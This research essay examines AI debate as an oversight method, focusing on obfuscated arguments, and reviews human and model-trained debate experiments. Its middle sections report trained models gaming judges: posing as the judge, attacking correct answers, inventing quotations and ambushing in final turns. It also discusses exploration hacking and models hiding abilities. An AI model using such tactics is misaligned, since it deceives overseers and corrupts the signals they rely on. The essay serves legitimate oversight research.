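| Physics, 2019–2020 | Yes, by repeated splitting | Yes | Dishonest debaters looked for any way to win | Some quotations |
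| Stories, 2022–2024 | Hardly, since one story held all the evidence | Unlikely, as they had the story | Debaters tried to win, and researchers optimised some models to persuade | Quotations from the story |
| COVID-19 | No, three rounds | Unlikely, as they had sources | Instructions to argue a side, but no training | Citations |
| New technologies | No, 600 words in all | Unlikely, as the claims were simple facts | Instructions to argue a side, but no training | No text to quote |
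| Law, surgery and Lojban | No, one argument per side | Possibly, as the model was often wrong | No | Only by asking the model |
| Detective stories | No, six speeches | Unlikely, as they shared all the facts | Instructions to use set tricks | Facts from the story, which the judge could not read |

Only the physics debates combined a large argument, a flaw that neither side could find, and a debater who wanted to exploit it. They are the only debates in the table without an accuracy figure.

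Short transcripts alone do not rule out obfuscation. In a recursive debate, Alice can defend an argument with a million final claims in only 20 splits. But in the later studies the debaters did not split claims repeatedly, and the judge considered the whole exchange. Even if Alice had split a claim in two on each of her three turns, her argument would have had only eight final claims, and Bob could have discussed them all.

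Accuracy is also an average over the arguments that debaters made. Suppose people answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own and 700 with debate. An obfuscated argument is possible on 200 of the questions, but the dishonest debaters in the study never think of using one, and the honest debaters win 140 of those 200 debates, the same 70% as elsewhere. If later dishonest debaters learn to obfuscate and win all 200, the number of correct answers falls to 560, fewer than people got without debate. The original study would have reported 700 whether or not any of the questions allowed an obfuscated argument.

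The wrong verdicts are also of little help in assessing the theoretical counterexamples. Judges in the COVID-19 study were still wrong after about 134 of the 448 debates. Some may have distrusted a source or misunderstood a claim, and others may have held on to what they already believed. The accuracy figures don't distinguish these causes from an honest debater's failure to find a flaw.

These studies are still useful evidence for the practical claim. If people judge better after hearing both sides, debate may be worth using on questions like these with models that have not been trained to win. The results do not carry over to the safety claim, which concerns debaters that have had strong incentives to look for arguments that beat the judge.

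### Irving's complaint about later experiments

Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, has made much the same criticism. In the comments on his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen, he wrote that experiments since the original work on debate had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had led to too little experimental work on the details.

Barnes replied that researchers should ask whether a scheme very reliably gets the right answer. If they ask only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need a great many debates, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources. Irving agreed that Barnes's experiments had been held to a higher standard than some of the later ones.

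Detecting a small effect of obfuscated arguments can require a very large number of debates. Suppose such arguments turned one in 50 right verdicts into a wrong one, lowering accuracy from 70% to 68.6%. In 448 debates, that would change about six verdicts, while chance alone could move accuracy by four percentage points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 17,000 debates with obfuscation and as many without it. At 11 minutes each, the average in the COVID-19 study, these debates would take judges more than 6,000 hours.

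More debates would not be enough if the debaters never made an obfuscated argument. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study designed to produce such arguments and count how often they win with human judges.

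## What training language models to debate has shown

A model in training can pick up a dishonest strategy by stumbling on one that wins, whereas a person has to think of the strategy first. Suppose a debater tries a trick in one debate out of 1,000, and the trick wins 90% of the time while the debater's other arguments win 50%. If each round of training increases the use of a strategy in proportion to its win rate, the debater will use the trick in more than half of its debates after 12 rounds.

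Telling a model to deceive is a weaker test than training it to. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. It fooled a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when told to deceive more strategically. These rates apply only to the two strategies the researchers specified, and training might find others.

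But training can reinforce only what a model sometimes tries. Models may have difficulty discovering obfuscated arguments, because an incomplete attempt whose flaw is still easy to see will usually lose.

### Competition mathematics at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a debate experiment that used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. One model, of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who wrote the solutions, and Bob, who criticised them. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each debate eight times and did not change during training. Alice's reward was the share of the eight votes she won, and Bob got the rest.

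The researchers had the right answers but kept them out of training, except in a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly. On problems outside the training set, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when she trained against the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training with the right answers. This gain of two percentage points is based on only three runs without debate and four with it, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty.

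They put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less closely. Alice learned to add comments posing as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability is valuable because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

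Bob behaved worse, learning to attack correct solutions even when his instructions told him to confirm them, because attacking earned more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply to him compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

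Kenton and colleagues accept some lying from Bob, since developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They are less comfortable with the word limit that keeps him from overwhelming the judge, because it may also prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw. Bob can point out a wrong step in a calculation in 150 words, but he would struggle to show that a long argument depends on something neither debater could know.

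One of their side experiments comes close to what obfuscated arguments require, a debater who knows that an answer is wrong but cannot show why. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy. They did not study these transcripts in detail, so it is unclear whether Bob could find the flaws in the solutions he knew were wrong. They also reported no search for obfuscated arguments in the main experiment.

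### Right answers that the judge rejected

In July 2026, another team reported a similar experiment, in which two copies of the open model Qwen3-30B debated competition problems before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The solutions became more accurate during training, and under this judge they improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge's verdicts got worse, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

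The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, including correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then declared it wrong in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

The solutions improved while the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. At first the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so 77 of its verdicts are correct. Later it accepts only 20% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so just 41 verdicts are correct. Training still favours right solutions, because they are twice as likely as wrong ones to earn a reward. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything,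 right and wrong solutions would earn the same reward, and training would no longer favour the right ones.

The results come from a single run of each version. Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the team limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens. The team read transcripts to find out why the verdicts were getting worse, but did not report looking for obfuscated arguments.

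### Why training found a different failure

In the theoretical counterexample, Alice wins with a false answer because Bob cannot find the flaw, but in these two experiments the critic attacked correct answers by inventing flaws. The theorems could not have predicted this because they assume the judge's verdict on a final claim is correct.

The July result resembles Barnes's completeness problem, but she was concerned with arguments too large for anyone to check. Here the judge could see the whole solution, and emphatic language still swayed it.

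Kenton and colleagues also found a possible reason why debaters learn simple tricks first. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A debater can use the same harsh language everywhere but has to build a new obfuscated argument for each question. Training would therefore probably reinforce harsh language long before it produced obfuscated arguments.

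So the counterexample was a poor guide to what would go wrong first. It may still be right about what would go wrong once developers had a judge that ignored bluster. The July team suggested penalising the critic for false criticisms that the other debater exposes, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but neither change would help with a flaw that no debater can find.

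### A prover that hardly changed

Only one of these experiments used a protocol that theorists had designed to deal with obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate. One player splits a claim into subclaims, and the other estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. The questions were about long stories, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the subclaims.

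Most of the training failed to teach the models anything. With one-billion-parameter models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training and earned a mostly negative average reward. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the story.

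In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the players converged on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or on uninformative play. The evidence for exploitation is weak, because the prover hardly changed and so cannot have learned much of a strategy. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. That is possible, but they updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100. Training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days. Results from models that cannot yet write coherent subclaims are little evidence about whether more capable ones would learn honest play.

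Guan and Hou do not think their results refute prover-estimator debate. They say that they kept the trees of subclaims shallow, which ruled out many of the cases where obfuscation arises, and that they did not build arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. The models that checked the subclaims were also far more capable than the debaters, the reverse of the situation the safety claim describes.

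### When a critic helps a weak judge

Debate can improve training only if it gives the judge useful information, and researchers can test that without training a model. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a stronger model to propose solutions to logic, mathematics and programming problems, and a weaker model to judge whether each solution was correct. In debate, the stronger model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

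The table shows the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
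| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate did no better than showing the judge the solution alone, so the consultant's speeches apparently made the judge do worse. Carro and colleagues also got mixed results with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not significantly.

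In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. But even the judges that benefited often made the same mistakes as the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it gets right) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably tends to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

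This is a serious weakness if the critic has an incentive to mislead. The critic in these experiments had none, and a commenter objected that the method was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they hoped to train debaters in both adversarial and non-adversarial games. They did not test for obfuscated arguments, which they treated as a concern for other protocols.

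When Arcadia Alignment selected the solutions to programming problems that a judge scored highest, from as many as 20, accuracy fell if the judge worked alone, and adding a critic removed the effect. Arcadia Alignment also found that optimising the critic added little. This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because long training gives Alice far more opportunity to find an unchanging critic's weak points than a choice among 20 solutions does. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and has left debates that split problems into subclaims for later work.

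### The limits of known answers and weak judges

The DeepMind experiment is the best evidence so far for the practical claim. Training with debate produced more accurate answers than training against the same judge alone, and the improvement lasted, though debate took more training steps. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, developers have already used something similar in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, with one model criticising proofs and another criticising the criticisms.

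But when the answers are known, developers can reward correct ones directly, which worked better than debate. They need debate for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, where it is much harder to measure whether debate helps. Kenton and colleagues expect that on such tasks a judge may find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

Problems with known answers also tend to let an honest critic win with a short refutation, such as an input on which a program fails or an example that a proposed solution to a logic puzzle doesn't fit. An obfuscated argument is possible only on a question where no such refutation is available. Some of the mathematics solutions may have been long enough to contain flaws that neither player could find. Nobody reported looking for such flaws, so these experiments can't rule them out.

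The judges were also not far behind the debaters in ability. Working alone, the DeepMind judge solved 66.7% of the problems outside the training set, eight percentage points below Alice's best score. Turning off its reasoning made it less able to work through a solution, but it still came from the same family of models as Alice and was trained on similar data. A person supervising a far more capable system may lack the concepts needed to follow its arguments, but might also recognize at once that bold type and capital letters are not evidence. The successes and failures of these weak judges therefore can't settle the safety claim.

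## What results would confirm a counterexample or show it harmless

In her 2025 comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes gave several reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments would do little harm. Such arguments may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims. Honest debaters may usually have a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. If neither is true, theorists might still find a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it.

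Each hope suggests something researchers could measure:

1. For what share of false claims can a debater build an argument whose flaw an equally knowledgeable opponent cannot find?
2. For what share of the questions that experts answer correctly can they also give a compact, stable argument?
3. How often can a judge tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one of the same size?

A good enough result on any one of these would make obfuscated arguments a minor problem. Suppose dishonest debaters can obfuscate on 50% of questions, honest experts have no stable argument for 40% of those, and judges accept half of the resulting obfuscated arguments. Debate would then reward an obfuscated wrong answer on at most 10% of questions. If experts lacked a stable argument for only 2% of the questions open to obfuscation, that limit would fall to 0.5%.

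### Can other experts find the flaw?

The people who built the OpenAI physics arguments were also the ones who judged their flaws hard to find, so researchers could start by giving such arguments to other experts. They would draw perhaps 50 false claims at random from a field, to avoid picking only confusing ones. One group of experts would write arguments for these claims using Barnes and Christiano's recipe. A second group with the same training would know that the conclusions are false and, each time an argument splits, would choose the branch they think contains the flaw.

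The most useful measure is how often experts choose the correct branch. Guessing between two branches is right 50% of the time, so accuracy near 50% on most claims would confirm that neither debater can find the flaw. An expert has to be right about 99% of the time to reach the flaw reliably in a debate with ten splits. Accuracy above 99% would show that the recipe usually fails, but researchers would need about 300 choices without a mistake to be 95% confident that accuracy is that high.

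They should also record whether experts become more accurate with more time. If accuracy rises steadily between an hour and a day, the problem is unlike factoring, and an honest AI debater would probably benefit from more computing power.

Scoring the experts is awkward, because whoever writes a good obfuscated argument does not know where the flaw is either. Researchers could multiply two large primes and keep the factors secret, or pay specialists to check every claim in a tree of 32. For experiments on oversight in general, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* using research problems that people solved after an AI model's training data ends. The model could then debate subclaims that were settled only after that date. Other researchers have published long solutions in medicine, mathematics and other fields with errors marked by experts,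 but the marks cover only the errors that those experts found.

### Do honest experts have a stable argument?

Obfuscation does less damage if the honest debater can offer an argument that the judge can check. To find out how often this is possible, researchers would take questions from the work they want AI systems to do and ask experts who know the right answers to write the most robust arguments they can, each as a tree of subclaims.

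Researchers could score these trees with a method from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. A standard calculation called a linear program gives the sensitivity $\rho$ of each split once an expert has said which subclaims are true and how they combine. With three rounds of splitting, catching a lie takes on the order of 64 human judgements if $\rho = 4$ and 8,000 if $\rho = 20$. Researchers could set a limit on $\rho$ in advance and count the questions for which an expert finds an argument that stays below it.

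The expert also has to know the answer to every subclaim, a requirement Irving listed alongside stability and compactness in the 2025 discussion. Without it, he said, a mathematical trick could rewrite a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. Alice cannot use such evidence if she cannot work out what it shows.

If experts found a stable argument for 95 of 100 questions, a judge could reject every fragile argument and lose few right answers. A count of only 40, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, would confirm Barnes's completeness problem for questions of that kind. But experts may overlook stable arguments, so the count is a lower limit. Researchers should let the experts practise and see whether the count rises.

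Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, proposed a dataset of especially hard cases, which he called "proof advice" problems. An example is whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge does not. A dishonest debater can offer a correct proof that uses unusual techniques, so they do not have to defend bad mathematics. The honest debater has to explain why the textbook would probably have chosen a different proof.

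Pfau meant these problems to stand in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. He thought it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this area. Barnes's second hope would look much stronger if experts could usually find stable arguments even here. If they could not, the hope might still hold for ordinary questions.

When people weigh evidence informally, as they often do, nobody can calculate $\rho$. An experiment proposed in *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), would help. Researchers would make small changes to the inputs of an oversight scheme used by people and see how much the results change. AISI knew of no earlier work on this.

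For example, if a conclusion needs a majority of 99 papers, reversing one at random overturns it about half the time when 50 papers support it, but never when 66 do. However, random changes can make an argument look more stable than it is, because stability is defined by the worst possible pattern of errors.

### Can judges tell the two kinds apart?

Judges could ignore obfuscated arguments if they could recognise them. To test whether they can, one author would write an honest argument for a true claim and an obfuscated argument for a false one, with the same subject, length and number of claims. The honest argument should be fragile too, since the judge might otherwise recognise it by its structure. The judge would read both and say which is honest.

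With 200 pairs and one judgement on each, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.07$$

or about seven percentage points. If judges chose correctly in half of the pairs, their true accuracy would probably be no higher than 57%, which would confirm that they cannot reliably discount obfuscated arguments. An accuracy of 95% or more would suggest that such arguments are mostly harmless before these judges, at least until debaters learn to disguise them.

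The margin is wider if the pairs are not independent. Suppose ten authors write 20 pairs each, and results on pairs by the same author have a correlation of 0.1. The 200 pairs then give as much information as about 69 independent ones, and the margin grows to 12 points.

An intermediate result could still be useful. In the earlier example with 80 honest and 20 obfuscated arguments, a judge who classified three-quarters of each kind correctly would accept 60 honest arguments and five obfuscated ones. About 8% of the accepted arguments would be false, compared with 20% if the judge accepted everything, but the judge would also reject 20 honest arguments.

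A protocol might do better by also using what the debaters understand, as Barnes suggested. Researchers could measure this understanding by making many copies of an argument, planting an error in a randomly chosen step of each, and checking how often the debaters find the branch that contains it.

If an argument has an even chance of containing a flaw and debaters search it and find nothing, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 5% if they usually find 95% of planted errors, but only to 47% if they find 10%. If debaters found most planted errors in mathematical proofs but few in arguments about the factors of a number, a protocol could accept the proofs and reject the other arguments. If they did equally badly on honest and obfuscated arguments, a protocol could not use their detection rate to tell the two apart.

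### Rewarding debaters for obfuscating

Experiments with human authors cannot show whether AI debaters would learn to obfuscate, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training may well lead to obfuscation in some settings, because it emerged naturally in the OpenAI debates.

A direct test would reward Alice for winning with answers that both debaters know are false, then repeat the training with more capable debaters. Alice and Bob should start as copies of the same model, since a stronger Alice might win only because she knew more. Bob should also be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she uses. Irving thought Alice should not be able to hide a flaw from Bob under these conditions.

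The judge's mistakes could also spoil the experiment, since debaters in earlier training runs won with harsh language and invented quotations. In a recursive debate the judge rules only on the last claim, so researchers could replace the judge with an answer key for these final claims. This would remove most of the reward for such tactics. Researchers would still have to work out why Alice won each debate, since accuracy figures do not show this. In consultancy experiments with people, for instance, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many errors to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

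Researchers could stop training Alice and continue training Bob. If he began to win, he had probably lacked practice at finding her flaws. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for a different problem, exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A model that could obfuscate might hide that ability from researchers in the same way. Buhl and colleagues also suggest having a trusted model write many answers and keeping the best, to estimate how much reward a model could gain by exploring more.

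The experiment also needs some questions on which obfuscation is known to be possible, such as questions about factoring. If Alice fails to obfuscate even on those, her failure on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that obfuscation is impossible on them.

The result would confirm the counterexample if, as both debaters improved, Alice won more debates because Bob could not find the flaws in her arguments, and further training did not let him catch up. It would suggest that obfuscation is harmless if Alice almost never won this way on ordinary questions but readily obfuscated about factoring.

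Suppose she wins none of 100 debates on ordinary questions. The true rate is then probably below about 3%, because at that rate she would have had only about a 5% chance of losing every debate:

$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.048$$

This limit applies only to those debaters and that kind of question.

### Why one level of skill is not enough

Suppose a researcher considers three possibilities equally likely: obfuscated arguments are harmful at any level of skill, harmful only above the level the researcher can test, or harmless. The researcher therefore assigns harm a probability of two-thirds. The researcher then runs an experiment that would certainly detect harm at the tested level, and finds none.

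This rules out the possibility that harm occurs regardless of level, but it does not distinguish between the other two possibilities, which are now equally likely. The probability of harm has fallen only to one half, even though the experiment was perfect and gave the best possible result.

A test with more skilled debaters would help. In the table, the researcher initially thought that if harm began above the first level, it was as likely to begin by the second level as beyond it.

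| Possibility | Before testing | No harm at first level | No harm at second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at any level | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful from the second level | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Harmful only above the second level | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Harmless | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Tests at several levels can also reveal a trend. Suppose researchers run 400 debates at each of three levels, and Alice wins 4, 12 and 36 of them by obfuscating. Her success rate triples each time, and if this continued it would reach 27% at the next level. If she instead wins 4, 5 and 3, there is no sign of growth. A researcher who tested only the first level would see 4 wins in both cases and could not tell them apart.

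The study by Engels and others is a precedent, although it varied the gap in ability between overseer and model. A test of obfuscated arguments should improve Alice and Bob together while keeping the judge the same, because the theory concerns debaters of equal ability.

A flat trend does not rule out a sudden change later. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped more than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain capability level, and obfuscation might have a similar threshold. Tracking Bob's accuracy at each split could give an earlier warning than counting the debates he loses. If his accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99% and then to 97%, his chance of reaching the flaw in a debate with ten splits would fall from 99% to 90% and then to 74%.

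The safety claim will always involve some extrapolation, but researchers can extrapolate from a trend over several levels and check their prediction on the next model.

### Few deep debates or many short ones

Most later experiments with people used many short debates and compared them with a baseline. Barnes prefers fewer, deeper debates with well-informed, trained judges who engage closely with the arguments. Irving had been urging Pfau to adopt a similarly high standard. He thought it was essential to get the design right before running more human studies, so he asked Pfau and Barnes to discuss it in detail, and Barnes agreed.

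The two approaches need very different numbers of debates. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in judges' accuracy from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 350 debates and as many sessions with the baseline. If judges get all of 29 deep debates right, researchers can be 95% confident that the judges' accuracy on such questions is above 90%. Even at four hours each, the 29 debates would take judges less time than 700 sessions of 11 minutes.

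One wrong verdict would raise the number needed from 29 to 46. The debaters would also need far more time to prepare, and a small study can cover only a few kinds of question.

A baseline is worth keeping because the practical claim is a comparison. A debate scheme that is right 92% of the time would be a poor choice if the model's own answer were right 95% of the time. Recchia and colleagues designed their study mainly to provide a stronger simple baseline for future work. When a deep study misses its target, a baseline can also show whether debate helped at all.

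Deep debates are clearly better for testing obfuscated arguments, because short exchanges leave little room for them. The dishonest debaters also need both the skill and a reason to obfuscate, since judges might be right 29 times out of 29 because nobody tried to. Researchers could easily add a baseline by asking other judges to answer the same questions with only the model's own answer to help them.

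### What has started

UK AISI has called for several of these studies. It wants small trials that would improve the design of later experiments, and a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants. It also wants to know whether cross-examination helps, since later human experiments such as Michael's left it out. The theory requires a saved copy to question, and nobody can save a copy of a person, so researchers would need a substitute.

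AISI described prover-estimator debate as untested. Guan and Hou have trained small language models to play it, but nobody seems to have published a trial with people. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI have proposed a related exercise. One team would tell an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers, another team would look for them with AI help, and the researchers would record which kinds of error the second team missed.

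Funding has been available for work of this kind. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026, chosen from more than 800 applications, and put the total funding at £27 million. Of the three projects it described in detail, one, at the non-profit LawZero, includes a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The others apply economics to the control of AI systems and try to make training more predictable.

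None of the three is a study of debate with human participants, though the 60 projects include work in cognitive science. AISI planned to open another round of applications that summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. AISI did expect to offer other academic grants.

### Applying the same standard to amplification

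Researchers could measure shared errors in amplification by giving the same subquestions to two copies of a model. Suppose each copy gets 1,000 of 100,000 subquestions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten. If both give the same wrong answer on 500, they share half of their errors, and adding more copies to a vote will probably not remove most of those 500.

If every step has to be right, a shared error rate of 0.5% per step would give a 100-step task about a 61% chance of success. A result close to ten would be much more encouraging, provided the questions resembled the intended work. The million-move puzzle showed that errors can be manageable when the steps are tiny, but every copy may make the same mistake on questions that require judgement.

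Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of a model may share errors because they have the same weights and training data. In their example, ten research papers each give evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), and all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong about six times in a million. But if the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and every paper would be wrong if it were, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

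One proposed test is whether models correctly combine their predictions about related events. If the combined forecasts were well calibrated, that would suggest amplification can handle shared errors of this kind. Consistent overconfidence would confirm the problem, even if every subanswer looked reasonable.

Researchers could again use matched pairs to test whether people can recognise bad decompositions. In each pair, one decomposition would contain only subquestions that the copies can answer, and the other would include some that they cannot. A person would choose between them without knowing the answer to the original question. If people chose correctly only about 50% of the time and the final answers were worse than a single copy's, that would confirm Barnes's concern about amplification. If people rejected nearly all the bad decompositions and found better ones, the problem would be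 mostly harmless on those tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is useful only if people can judge each subtask more easily than the whole task, and they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Researchers could study this by choosing tasks that experts can check but non-experts cannot, then comparing how accurately non-experts judge the subtasks and the whole task.

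Researchers would need to test more than one round of amplification to see whether errors grow as it continues. They could start one model with an error rate above the break-even rate of about 0.35% calculated earlier and another with a rate below it, then train each for several rounds. If errors are independent, the first should become less reliable and the second more reliable. If both became less reliable, the likely reasons would be shared errors or bad decompositions, which the researchers could look for in the subanswers.
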